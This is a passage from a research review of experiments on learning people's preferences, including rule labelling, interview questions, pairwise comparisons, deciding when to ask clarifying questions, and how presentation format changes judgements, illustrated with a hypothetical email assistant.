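Boecking and colleagues also derive a score for how much a rule contributes. The score is (2α − 1) × l, where α is the rule's accuracy on the texts it labels and l is the share of all texts that it labels. A rule that is right 70% of the time on 10% of the texts scores 0.040, and one that is right 95% of the time on 5% of the texts scores slightly higher, at 0.045. A rule that is right half the time scores zero, however many texts it labels. For a yes-or-no label, α is the purity of the rule's descriptor,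 provided the rule gives the label that is most common among the texts it covers.

Boecking and colleagues had nine people with a computer science background judge rules for two sets of reviews. They compared this with ordinary active learning, in which a simulated labeller gave the correct label for each uncertain review. They also timed people judging rules and labelling reviews. Multiplying the average times by the number of questions gives the following comparison.

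| Reviews | Judging 200 rules | Labelling enough reviews to match the result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 28 minutes | about 600 reviews, 1 hour 43 minutes |
| IMDb films | 20 minutes | over 1,000 reviews, more than 6 hours 45 minutes |

The difference is larger for films mainly because film reviews take longer to read. Labelling one took 24 seconds on average, against 10 for a product review. The comparison is also slightly unfair to rules, because the simulated labeller made no mistakes, whereas real people mislabelled about 2% of the product reviews and 9% of the film reviews.

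This is the best evidence from real people that judging rules can save effort, and the questions were close to description queries. Users could look at four snippets of matching reviews but were told to judge the rule first and use the snippets only if necessary. They accepted most of the accurate rules and made few mistakes.

But they only had to decide whether a rule was better than chance. The words that users accepted as signs of a bad film included "reason" and "decent". A few weak rules do little harm when many others are combined with them. If the user gives a single answer about the 120 forwards, there are no other rules to correct it. The user would also have to judge whether nearly all the forwards deserve the same label, which is much harder than judging whether most of them do.

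The time saving disappeared when Boecking and colleagues tried the method on photographs. Each "rule" was a group of similar pictures with no description. Users looked at a cluster of up to 20 pictures and 15 more from the wider group, then judged whether one label would suit them. This took 8.8 seconds on average, against 4.1 seconds to label a single picture. Each answer still covered many more pictures, but much of the saving on text seems to come from how quickly people can read a word. Huang, Yang and Fu (2026) also ask about groups of items in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning*, for example whether they all belong to a given class. They argue that people can compare several images at once, so the effort may grow more slowly than the group's size.

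### Mixing rules and examples

Judging single-word rules no longer beat labelling examples when later researchers used stronger text models. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* compares the method of Boecking and colleagues with ordinary active learning on six text tasks, including spam, film reviews and news topics. Simulated experts answered up to 100 questions for each method. Judging rules gave an average F1 of about 75 out of 100, and the best way of choosing examples to label gave 76.1.

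One likely reason is that the later study represents texts with BERT, a language model that already places texts with similar meanings close together, so one labelled review can help a classifier label others that use different words. Boecking and colleagues used word counts, which don't capture similarity in meaning. The later study also began with 20 labelled texts per class, which may have left less for rules to add.

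Its own system, INTERVAL, gets a much better result by asking both kinds of question. In each round, it picks an uncertain text and asks the expert to label it. It then searches for rules that would give this text the same label, apply to at least 100 unlabelled texts, and are right at least 75% of the time on labelled texts. The expert judges the best of these rules and can still see the text as an example.

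In one case, India's prime minister comments on the country's development in a news report, and the expert labels the report "World". The system proposes three clues for that label: the phrase "prime minister", a language model's guess that the text is about politics, and the word "international". The expert accepts the first two and rejects the third, because "international" is also common in business news.

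INTERVAL's features are a step towards descriptors written in ordinary language. It gives a language model a sentence with a blank, such as "Overall, the experience is ...", and uses the words the model suggests as features. A rule can then cover reviews that suggest a terrible experience even if they never use the word "terrible". In a test without expert feedback, automatically extracted rules that included these features had an average F1 of 77.5, compared with 64.6 for rules based only on words and short phrases. Rules written by experts had an average F1 of 76.8.

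With expert feedback, mixing questions helped at every budget. The table shows average F1 when a rule question costs the same as an example.

| Number of questions | Examples only | Rules and examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 73.9 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 76.1 | 82.8 |
| 250 | 79.9 | 86.2 |

Ten questions that mixed rules and examples did as well as 100 labelled examples. The combination mattered too, since INTERVAL scored only 78.2 when all 100 of its questions were about rules. Most of the benefit came from asking about one rule per example. Allowing up to five rules lowered the score slightly, because the extra rules tended to be inaccurate or redundant.

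A rule may take longer to judge than an example, so the study also increased the assumed time per rule until the advantage disappeared. On average, the mixture stayed ahead as long as a rule took no more than about five times as long as an example. The limit was nine times for restaurant reviews but only twice for sorting questions by type. In Boecking and colleagues' study, judging a rule took on average 0.2 to 0.8 times as long as labelling an example on text, and about twice as long on photographs. The times for text are well below these limits, but the rules people judged there were single words. A rule about how a language model would complete a sentence probably takes longer to judge.

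All of these results assume an expert who never misjudges a rule. The simulated expert used the true labels to calculate how often a rule was right on the texts it covered, and accepted the rule if that share was above a set threshold. A real editor asked about "international" would have to estimate what mix of world and business stories contain the word. The paper did not test real experts, which it says would have been too expensive, so its cost limits are best read as upper bounds.

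The researchers also trained more than 1,000 combinations of classifiers and expert-written rules on each dataset. On all six datasets, the accuracy of the combined rules predicted the final classifier's performance better than their coverage did, though on news topics the two mattered almost equally. This result can help in choosing descriptors. For example, the email assistant may learn more from asking about "forwards salary information outside the company" than about "forwards a message outside the thread", even if the first phrase matches far fewer emails.

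### Asking which feature mattered

Most readers agree on labels for sentiment and news topics, but whether an assistant's behaviour is acceptable depends more on the person. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) studies a task closer to that, in which a self-driving car learns how a particular passenger likes it to drive.

The standard method shows the passenger two drives in the same traffic situation and asks which is better. Basu and colleagues add a second question: which feature contributed most to the preference? The passenger chooses from seven, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. The system assumes that her overall score for a drive is

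R = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₇Φ₇,

where each Φ measures one feature over the whole drive and each θ is the weight she gives it. The aim is to learn the weights.

The second answer narrows down the weights in a way that the comparison alone cannot. Suppose two drives differ by 0.2 in speed and 0.1 in distance from other cars, and the passenger says that distance mattered most. If she is right about her own reasons, distance has more than twice the weight of speed. A choice between two drives gives at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among seven features adds up to 2.8 more. To allow for mistakes, the system treats the feature with the largest weighted difference as the most likely answer rather than a certain one.

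Basu and colleagues first tested the system on simulated passengers, with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions each. The system learned the weights faster when it asked the additional question, whether the passengers answered perfectly or made mistakes. To set a realistic rate of mistakes, they ran a pilot with a few real people. Unexpectedly, people's choices between drives were much more consistent with their estimated preferences when they were also asked the additional question. The parameter that measures this consistency rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives whose scores differ by 0.5, that means choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%.

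Thinking about reasons may have helped, and people in the pilot believed that it had. But the system also chose different pairs of drives when it planned to ask about features. The two drives in each of those pairs differed in only a few respects, which could have made them easier to compare even without the second question. The pilot can't separate this effect from the effect of thinking about reasons.

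In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type. For each of ten new situations, the researchers generated a drive from each set of learned preferences and asked the students to choose one. The students chose the drive based on the combined questions 74% of the time and rated it closer to what they wanted.

This result comes from real people judging behaviour by their own standards, so it is more relevant to acceptability than a test on film reviews. However, the study matched the number of questions but not the effort. Each combined question asks for two answers, and the paper doesn't report how long the answers took. The students might have answered many more plain comparisons with the same effort. They had also just watched both drives when they named a feature, so the study supports asking people to explain their judgement of cases they have been shown, which is easier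 than judging a description with nothing to look at.

The simulations also tested letting people answer "I don't know" to the second question. For the one set of true weights reported, this option raised the probability the system assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the system also used predictions of which questions people would skip to choose its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected an improvement and suspect that these predictions interacted badly with their method for choosing questions. An email assistant that allows "it depends" as an answer could have the same problem if it gives too much priority to avoiding that reply.

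Another limitation is that people can only choose from a list of seven features. If a passenger dislikes sudden braking, which is not on the list, she has to pick the nearest option, and the system will learn the wrong weight from her answer.

### What changes when language models label text cheaply

In the older studies, rules saved work because one answer about the word "terrible" could label hundreds of reviews. A language model can now label those reviews without being told that "terrible" is a bad sign, so much of that advantage is gone for tasks like this. People's answers are still useful where the model can't infer what they want, such as whether a particular firm allows its customers' complaints to be sent to a courier.

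*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines rules, active learning and a language model in one system. Users build rules without writing code, by grouping phrases with similar meanings. For example, "agree with" and "trust" might form a group called "support". One rule could label a phrase from that group "favour", and another could label it "against" when a negation comes first, as in "I do not agree with Smith being president". The system then selects texts on which a classifier is unsure, the rules conflict, or no rule applies. For these texts, the language model suggests labels, more phrases and new rules, which the user can accept, change or ignore.

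Thirty-six people with a computer science background took part in the main test, in four groups of nine. One group labelled texts one at a time, another wrote rules in code, and the other two used DALL. GPT-3.5 Turbo also labelled the texts on its own. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL users' labels were about as accurate as those made one at a time and clearly more accurate than those from coded rules. On 10,000 tweets, DALL users reached 85% accuracy much sooner than people using either of the other tools. The group that could reuse its rules from the restaurant reviews also reached high accuracy quickly.

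These results are weaker evidence for rules than they appear. The study measured the accuracy of the labels, not of a model trained on them. A person labelling tweets one at a time must label at least 8,500 of the 10,000 to reach 85%, so almost any automatic method would be faster. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on a few hundred hand labels and used to label the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the DALL users' accuracy on the restaurant reviews in slightly less time, with no human labelling. It was slow on the 10,000 tweets, but it dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable.

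A second test shows where DALL's gains came from. Eighteen people sorted news articles by topic using rules alone, rules with active learning, or the full system, which adds a language model. With rules alone, accuracy stopped improving, partly because people kept seeing texts that their rules already covered. Active learning raised accuracy, and the full system raised it further and saved time. Users of the full system said they could often follow the model's suggestions. That works well for news topics, which the model can already identify. On a question of personal preference, a user who accepts most of the suggestions may end up with labels that reflect the model's output instead of their own preferences.

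If the language model does the labelling, people can also state their rules as instructions. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested how well this works without labelled examples to check against. Twenty people wrote instructions for rating the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They looked at the model's labels, revised the instructions, and repeated this at least four times. At the end, each person labelled tweets by hand so the researchers could compare the model's labels with that person's own.

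Only nine of the 20 people improved the model's accuracy, and many finished with worse labels than they started with. Reviewing more tweets in each round sometimes helped. DSPy, a tool that automatically improves instructions, did not reliably solve the problem because people had checked too few labels for it to learn from. He and colleagues recommend starting with at least a small set of hand-labelled examples.

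The study's participants wrote instructions themselves, which is harder than judging a rule that a system proposes. The study also had no group that spent the same time labelling examples, so it can't show which approach is better. But it shows that people can revise a general instruction several times while seeing the results and still move away from their own judgements.

When labelling takes little effort, people can therefore use a few examples to find out that a rule is wrong, even though those examples may be too few to train a model. Suppose a user tells the email assistant never to forward messages outside the thread, although she would approve a quarter of those forwards if she saw them. If she labelled 20 of them chosen at random, she would have only a 0.3% chance of finding no exceptions to her rule.

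## Do language models learn a person's preferences faster by asking in general terms or with cases?

When a language model interviews people about what they like to read, it learns more in five minutes from general questions than from labelled examples. On moral judgements and technical rules, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either kind of question. The main experiment, from 2023, didn't test whether general questions beat made-up cases by more than chance.

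In an interview, unlike in the older work on words and rules, each question can depend on the answers so far, and the person can reply in full sentences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They compare it with three other ways of telling a system what someone wants: labelling a fixed set of examples, labelling examples that the system picks one after another (active learning), and writing a prompt. GATE is interactive, like active learning, but lets people express themselves as freely as they would in a prompt.

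### Six ways to spend five minutes

The experiment had 388 participants, most of them recruited through the online study platform Prolific. Each person used one method on one topic for up to five minutes. The topics were which online articles the person would want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like well-formed email addresses. People differed on all three, and their answers on an average test case had an entropy of 0.77 bits, about what a 77 to 23 split would give.

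| Method | What the person did | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | Judged real news articles picked at random | Articles |
| Varied labelling | Judged real news articles drawn in turn from 15 clusters | Articles |
| Written prompt | Described their preferences in a short paragraph | All three |
| Generated cases | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up, such as an article on fusion cuisine | All three |
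| Yes-or-no questions | Answered questions such as whether they enjoy articles about health | All three |
| Open questions | Answered questions such as what their hobbies are and why they like them | All three |

The yes-or-no questions are mostly description queries, since they ask about a kind of article or theft. Some of the generated cases are complete examples, such as a made-up email address, while others, such as a made-up theft, are only one-sentence descriptions.

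GPT-4 wrote the questions and also made the predictions. Li and colleagues had it read the whole interview, or the list of labelled articles, and estimate how the person would judge new cases, rather than training a model on the answers. GPT-4 could therefore use its earlier training to generalise from a few labels.

The varied-labelling method spread its articles across clusters, whereas the standard active-learning loop would select the ones GPT-4 was least sure about. Li and colleagues tried the standard approach with simulated users, and it did about as well. The comparison is therefore probably fair to labelling, although nobody checked this with people.

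### A score that rewards speed and confidence

After the interview, each participant judged new cases: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the answer the person chose. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

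Li and colleagues recalculated the average score after each minute of the interview, subtracted GPT-4's score before any interview, and took the area under the resulting curve. Suppose two interviews end with a gain of 0.10, but one reaches it within the first minute and stays level, while the other improves steadily for all five minutes. The faster interview has an area of 0.45, almost twice the other's 0.25. In the earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) explain that the times exclude waiting for GPT-4 to respond, so a real interview would have taken longer.

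The score also favors confident predictions. Suppose that, given the interview, there is a 70% chance the person will say yes. A prediction of 0.7 then scores 0.58 on average, while a prediction of 1 scores 0.70. An interview can therefore raise the score by making GPT-4's predictions more extreme, even if it doesn't help GPT-4 identify which articles the person would like.

Li and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem by checking only whether GPT-4 gives higher probabilities to the cases a person accepts than to those they reject. The pattern was similar, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open questions, and the results varied more between people. They think the gains shrank because GPT-4 used its probabilities inconsistently from one case to the next. Part of the main result could also come from GPT-4 making bolder guesses.

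### Results on articles, bread and email addresses

Li and colleagues found the clearest result for articles, where open questions did significantly better than written prompts and both kinds of labelling. This held when a later model, GPT-4o, made the predictions from the same interviews. A likely reason is that reading interests cover broad topics, so an answer about hobbies helps predict reactions to many articles. But such an answer can be ambiguous, since someone who enjoys reading about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve.

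On the ethics of stealing bread, all three kinds of GATE question made GPT-4's guesses significantly better than they were before the interview, but none did significantly better than a written prompt. With about 30 people per method, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

Open questions also beat written prompts on email addresses, but the prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The questions could be compared only with written prompts, because there was no pool of real addresses to label. Of the three kinds of question, only generated cases improved significantly on GPT-4's initial guesses. Cases may suit technical rules better, since people may recognise a valid address more easily than they can say what makes it valid. This is weak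 evidence, because one method can reach significance and another miss it when the real difference between them is small.

Li and colleagues compared each GATE method with labelling and written prompts, but they report no significance tests between the GATE methods. The experiment therefore supports asking general questions over having people label real articles, but it doesn't establish that general questions do better than made-up cases on any topic. In the 2023 version, they report that yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in every setting, though the bread question had too few people to rule out chance. GATE methods as a whole did better than prompts in seven of ten comparisons on the area under the curve, and in six of ten on the absolute score.

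Much of the advantage of GATE methods seems to come from speed. They were still generally ahead after the full five minutes, but fewer of the differences were significant. GPT-4 learned most of what it could from the interviews early on. That speed is useful for an email assistant that can ask only two or three questions before its user loses patience, but it would help less if the assistant collected labels over several months.

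The boundary between general questions and cases was also less strict than the table suggests, because participants could answer in as much detail as they liked. In one interview, GPT-4 asked whether it would be ethical to steal bread from a large company to feed your family. The participant replied with a rule about motives, saying that stealing for their family would probably be fine but stealing to get back at the company would not. A yes-or-no answer would have left out that rule. Some answers to general questions were just as mixed. For example, one participant tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked political articles.

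### When the predictor misreads a general answer

The model that makes the predictions can change which questions look best. With GPT-4o, open questions fell behind on email addresses. Li and colleagues attribute this to noisy answers, which influenced GPT-4o's predictions more than GPT-4's. In their example, the interviewer asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign. The participant said no but later accepted "user@domain.edu", which GPT-4o had predicted they would reject.

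The participant's two answers are consistent, because someone can think a full stop is unnecessary and still accept an address that has one. GPT-4o seems to have read "not required" as "not allowed", so the error may be in how it interpreted the answer. The email assistant could make the same mistake. If it asks "Should I always copy in the original sender?" and the user says no, she probably isn't forbidding it. The answer to a question about one case is harder to misread in this way, because a yes to "user@domain.edu" settles at least that address.

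The interviewing model can also keep returning to one topic. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, a freely downloadable model, Mixtral did about as well overall. But after one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about almost nothing else. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about running as preparation for a disaster. Newer models may handle a change of subject better, but a general question can still waste time if it follows up a minor interest.

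### How much effort the questions took

Participants rated how mentally demanding their task was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found interviews less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. Open questions did best on articles but were not the easiest to answer. On bread and email addresses, people were more likely to report that the interview had raised points they hadn't considered, probably because the exceptions in those topics are less obvious.

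People who wrote prompts overestimated how complete their descriptions were. Before seeing the test cases, they rated how well their prompts covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 for articles and 5.4 for bread. After judging the cases, they lowered these ratings to 3.9 and 4.8. They evidently noticed what they had left out when they saw specific cases, which fits other evidence that people's criteria change as they look at outputs.

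An interview could also influence the preferences it is meant to measure. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a prompt. The shares were similar, so the interviews didn't seem to push people in one direction. The check would miss changes that cancelled out, such as one person becoming stricter about stealing while another became more lenient.

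### The test cases were also texts

GATE compares general questions with specific ones, not descriptions with the things they describe. Its test cases were also written descriptions. Participants rated each article from its source, title and a one-paragraph description, without reading it, and the scenarios about stealing bread were short written accounts. If a description made a dull article sound interesting, neither the interview nor the test would reveal the problem.

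The email addresses are a partial exception. Participants saw the whole address, so for that topic the test does measure how well an interview predicts judgements of the actual item. But an address is short and has no hidden context, whereas a judgement of one of the email assistant's forwards may depend on an attachment or on something said earlier in the thread. A high score on GATE's test would show that the assistant could predict a user's reaction to a one-line summary of a forward, but she might react differently after opening the message.

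### Choosing the most informative pair

GATE leaves the choice of question to GPT-4, which follows an instruction to ask something informative but doesn't calculate how informative a question would be. Several of the same researchers later combined a language model with an explicit calculation. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, describe a system called OPEN, which learns how much weight a person gives to different features of an article:

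1. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. GPT-4 ranks them by likely importance. The system doesn't yet assume that the person likes or dislikes any of them, but it allows larger weights, positive or negative, for the features near the top.
3. A statistical model considers pairs of options, each with two of the ten features, and picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
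4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question and makes up an example article for each option.
5. The person chooses an option, and the system updates its estimate of the weights.

With ten features there are 45 possible options and 990 different pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all. The system represents its uncertainty as a large collection of "personas", each with its own set of weights. The probability that a persona prefers option A to option B is

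p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the sums of the weights for each option's features.

For example, suppose one persona gives science a weight of 1, sport 0.5, politics −0.5 and celebrities −1. It scores an option with science and politics at 0.5, and one with sport and celebrities at −0.5. The difference is 1, so the persona would choose the first option with probability 0.73. If the person does choose it, this persona counts for 0.73 in the next estimate, while a persona with the opposite tastes counts for 0.27. The system then draws new personas that resemble those that better predicted the person's choice.

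The system predicts which of two real articles a person will prefer by having a language model rate both on the ten features and then applying the learned weights. Handa and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of New York Times articles, which participants compared by headline and opening summary. Between 39 and 48 people took part in each version of the experiment. As in GATE, participants answered questions for five minutes, and faster gains earned a higher score. The score was based on the share of correct predictions, whereas GATE used a probability.

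The full system chose more useful pairs than GPT-4 did alone, and its predictions were more accurate than those GPT-4 made from the same answers. So the calculation helped both in choosing the questions and in keeping track of the weights.

Open questions complicate this result. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairs, including the pairs chosen by calculation. The complete OPEN system still did better, but its statistical model can't use free-form answers, so nobody has tested open questions with it. People may well convey more in an open answer than in a choice between two options, so OPEN's lead could come from making better use of a less informative answer.

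### What people need in order to answer

Handa and colleagues also removed the step that puts the question into words. Participants saw the options as lists of features coded as present or absent, with a written description of each feature, and had to work out what the options meant. The system learned significantly less from their choices. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

The informative question was still there, so a calculation alone isn't enough if people can't understand what it produces. The wording step supplied both a readable question and two example articles, and removing it seems to have removed both, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of plain wording from the benefit of seeing examples.

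People also described their own priorities poorly. Handa and colleagues asked them to rank the ten features by importance, then converted the ranks into weights in two ways. Neither set of weights predicted their choices well, and the weights learned from their answers did better. Ranking science above sport doesn't show how much more it matters, and that difference decides the choice when an article about science also has something the reader dislikes. A person who chooses between two combinations of features reveals something about these trade-offs without having to put a number on them.

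Participants found OPEN's questions about as demanding as the other kinds. Some complained that GPT-4's open questions were repetitive or ignored what they had said. When GPT-4 chose the pairs, people at first thought the questions had covered their preferences well, but their opinion fell sharply after they saw the test articles.

OPEN has two limitations that matter more for acceptability than for news. First, like the system in the driving study, it can't learn about anything missing from its fixed list of features. Second, a choice between options reveals only which one the person prefers. A user might rather the assistant forward a complaint to the courier than a salary discussion to a journalist, yet want it to do neither. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all of OPEN's predictions unchanged, so it can't determine which actions are acceptable. Including "do nothing and ask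 me" as an option would be one way around this, but Handa and colleagues didn't test it.

### Asking questions that people are able to answer

A question can be informative in theory but impossible to answer. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) tries to avoid such questions in a system that plans driving routes. The user first describes what they want, for example a safe, scenic route with little concern for time. A language model converts this description into several possible sets of weights for ten concepts, including safety, speed and scenery. The system then shows pairs of routes and asks which is better. Users can explain their choice or say why they can't choose.

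To pick a question, the system ranks the available pairs by how uncertain it is about the user's answer. It then goes through the top pairs in order, asking a language model whether the user could answer each one, given their comments on earlier questions, and uses the first pair that gets a yes. If none does, it uses the top-ranked pair.

This filter can help even if it is often wrong, as long as the language model approves answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. In the routing test, only 43% of the questions the system would otherwise have asked were answerable. In a separate check, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved 72% of answerable questions and 38% of unanswerable ones. Out of 100 questions from the routing test, it would approve about 31 that the user could answer and 22 that they could not, so 59% of the approved questions should be answerable. The actual figure was 58%. A small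 model, Mistral-7B, approved unanswerable questions slightly more often than answerable ones, so using it as the filter would have lowered the share of answerable questions.

About 64% of questions in general were answerable, and questions chosen for their uncertainty were harder to answer. This may be because the system measures uncertainty by calculating how close the choice would be under each possible set of weights, then averaging the results. This favours pairs of routes that would be nearly tied even if the system knew the user's weights exactly. Expected information gain excludes the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. An email assistant that always asked about the forwards it was least sure about could have the same problem, because the user may be torn about them too.

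The user's initial instructions in words made predictions more accurate. After five answers, a system that learned only from comparisons predicted 79% of route preferences correctly. Mahmud and colleagues raised this to 88% by also having GPT-4o interpret the instructions. In a second test, with a robot moving around a simulated home, the figures were 82% and 87%. The comparison-only system partly caught up as it received more answers, so the instructions helped most when there were few answers.

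Instructions can also mislead a model, as when GPT-4o mini inferred badly wrong weights from some of them in the simulated home. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of the comparison-only system, but the plans based on its weights were further from what the user wanted, with an average excess cost of 3.90 against 1.40. The filter for answerable questions brought only a modest gain there as well. About a fifth of the questions were answerable to begin with, and after 30 questions the filter had produced only two or three extra answers.

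Both tests used programs to simulate users. The programs gave instructions from a set of 50 templates and declined to answer when the two routes were too similar on the concepts they weighted most heavily. The language model had to learn only this one rule for when a user would decline. Real users might also skip a question because the map is hard to read or they are bored, and it is unknown how well the filter would predict that. The claim that MAPLE improves people's ability to answer therefore still needs a study with people, which Mahmud and colleagues leave to future work.

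### Deciding whether to ask at all

An assistant that asks before every action is tiresome, so it also has to recognise when a question is unnecessary. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, train a language model to decide this for everyday requests such as "recommend some coffee shops". Their method creates its own training data:

1. Five different language models answer the same request.
2. The system groups answers with similar meanings and calculates the entropy of the groups. If all five agree, the entropy is zero.
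3. Another model judges separately whether the request lacks essential information. If its verdict conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides.
4. If a question is needed, a language model writes three, each about a different missing detail.
5. A language model plays the user and answers each question. The five models then try the request again, and the system keeps the question that reduced their disagreement most.

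An entropy above 0.45 counts as a sign that clarification is needed. One dissenting answer out of five exceeds this threshold whether the logarithm is natural or base 2, so the test in effect checks whether all the models agree. Agreement is a reasonable sign that a request for coffee shops is clear, but a weaker sign that an action is acceptable, because five models might all forward a complaint to the courier for a user whose firm forbids it.

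Yang and colleagues then trained a fairly small model on about 10,000 of these examples, so that it could decide whether to ask without using the others. Across three sets of test requests, it decided correctly in 82%, 87% and 65% of cases. An earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples scored 81%, 90% and 64%. Choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement made a clearer difference. In a version without the final stage of training, it raised the share of questions about the right missing detail from 43% to 55% on one set, as judged by another language model.

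People's only role was to judge the finished questions. Three experts and a group of general users compared CLAIM's responses with those of other models, and in most comparisons they preferred CLAIM's more often than not. Ties were more common against larger models. But the judges hadn't written the requests and weren't waiting for an answer, so their ratings can't show whether answering a question gets people what they want, only that the question looks sensible.

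In the GATE study, Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the participants. Methods that did well with these simulated participants generally also did well with real ones on articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. A one-line description such as "you subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics" may be too simple to reproduce how a person weighs hunger against theft. Deciding whether a customer's complaint may go to a courier is more like the bread question, so simulated users are least dependable for this kind of judgement, which is what an email assistant most needs to ask about.

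## Do people give the same judgement when a case is described as when it is shown?

People often judge a case differently when it is described than when it is shown, though most of the evidence is indirect. The most direct test would show one group of people the email assistant's 200 uncertain actions in full, give another group a one-line description of each, and compare the answers. Several experiments come close by keeping the case the same and changing how it is presented or what people have to decide about it. Most measure only whether the judgements differ. If they do, at least one version leads some people away from the judgement they would make after full inspection, but the experiment doesn't show which.

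### The same replies, read and heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 exchanges from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, each with two alternative replies. About half the participants read the replies, and the others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Everyone first read the earlier part of the conversation. They rated each reply on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, then picked a favourite or declared a tie. The analysis included 94 people, and each reply received about nine ratings in each format.

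When the researchers averaged the ratings, readers and listeners favoured the same reply on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Agreement was higher where both groups had a clear favourite. There was no overall shift between formats, but a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of format vary from prompt to prompt. Preferences were stronger in audio for some prompts and in text for others, with a typical swing of about 13 points, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

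The figure of 53 is easy to over-interpret because two separate groups of readers wouldn't agree on every prompt either, and the main comparison has no second group of readers. As a rough guide, if the gap between two replies were as reliable as the ratings, two groups with identical underlying preferences would pick the same favourite about 78% of the time. Gaps are usually less reliable than ratings, so the true rate is probably lower. With only 100 prompts, the long-run rate of agreement between readers and listeners could also be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. Format probably changes which reply people prefer, but readers' preferences may still help predict listeners'.

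Readers and listeners seem to have paid attention to different things. In their written reasons, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often used "detail" and "response". Longer replies got higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was about 40% larger in text, perhaps because readers can see at a glance how long a reply is. Readers who picked a favourite had rated it an average of 42 points above the other reply, compared with 28 points for listeners. In a follow-up with different voices, this gap shrank when the voice was more expressive, which suggests that flat delivery caused part of it.

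Forty of the prompts made sense only with the previous turn. The favourite changed between formats on 68% of these, against 35% of the others. Broukhim and colleagues offer this dependence on context as one possible explanation of their results, but nobody has yet tested it with prompts chosen for the purpose. An email assistant is likely to handle many context-dependent cases, because whether forwarding a message is acceptable often depends on what someone wrote earlier in the thread.

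In an experiment on news photographs in *Symbolic Language, Embodied Worlds* (Jiang, 2026), people chose between captions written by journalists and by a language model, seeing either the photograph alone or the photograph with the full article. They preferred the model's captions 53% of the time without the article and 61% with it. But the model had also read the article before writing the second set, so the captions differed between the two conditions and the result can't show how context affects people's judgement of the same caption.

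Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability within each format and the difference between formats. Their closest test of validity compared readers' and listeners' scores with the ratings the original users gave at the time of their conversations. Readers' average score was within half a point of the original users' average, while listeners' average was 7 points higher. But similar averages don't show that readers and the original users liked the same replies, and the original users had also read the replies.

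Both groups in this study received every word of the reply, and neither judged a description. The study therefore shows that judgements can change even when no wording is lost. A one-line description of a forward also loses most of the wording, so it is reasonable to expect at least as much change, though this is an inference.

### How many raters each format needs

A single rater was unreliable in both audio and text. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or chance. For one rater, it was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text. Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of the noise. Three listeners or four readers are enough to bring the correlation above 0.5, which the researchers call moderate, and about nine raters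 brought it to 0.81 in audio and 0.74 in text. The difference between the formats could be due to chance.

These numbers depend heavily on which replies people judge. On one subset of 30 prompts, the figure for a single reader was only 0.09, and it would take about 11 readers to reach 0.5. A loop that selects uncertain outputs for people to judge will probably include more cases like these than a random sample would, and will need more people for each.

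Language models' scores may help predict when extra raters are worth adding. Broukhim and colleagues also had language models rate every reply, and human raters agreed more with each other when a model gave the two replies very different scores. One person's ratings picked the same favourite as the full panel on 76 to 78% of prompts where the gap between the model's scores was widest, and on 49 to 52% where it was narrowest. The researchers suggest using two raters when the gap is wide and three otherwise. Even nine raters left a lot of noise, so two or three are enough only for a rough answer.

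An audio trial took 136 seconds on average and a text trial took 79, so nine listeners take about as much time in total as 15 or 16 readers. Adding raters to either format makes its average steadier, but it won't bring readers and listeners into agreement if the two groups really judge differently.

### What is in the picture and whether it breaks a rule

A person's answer also depends on what they are asked to do with the facts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of finding out whether a photograph or an online comment broke a rule.

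One group answered three yes-or-no questions about what was in the item, such as whether an outfit showed a lot of skin, without seeing any rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting the item as a violation if the person had said yes to any of the three. A second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which of the three features justified their answer. Both groups saw the item itself, so the two methods should logically agree.

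They did not. People who reported features produced more violations in all four settings.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations from feature answers, on average |
|---|---|---|
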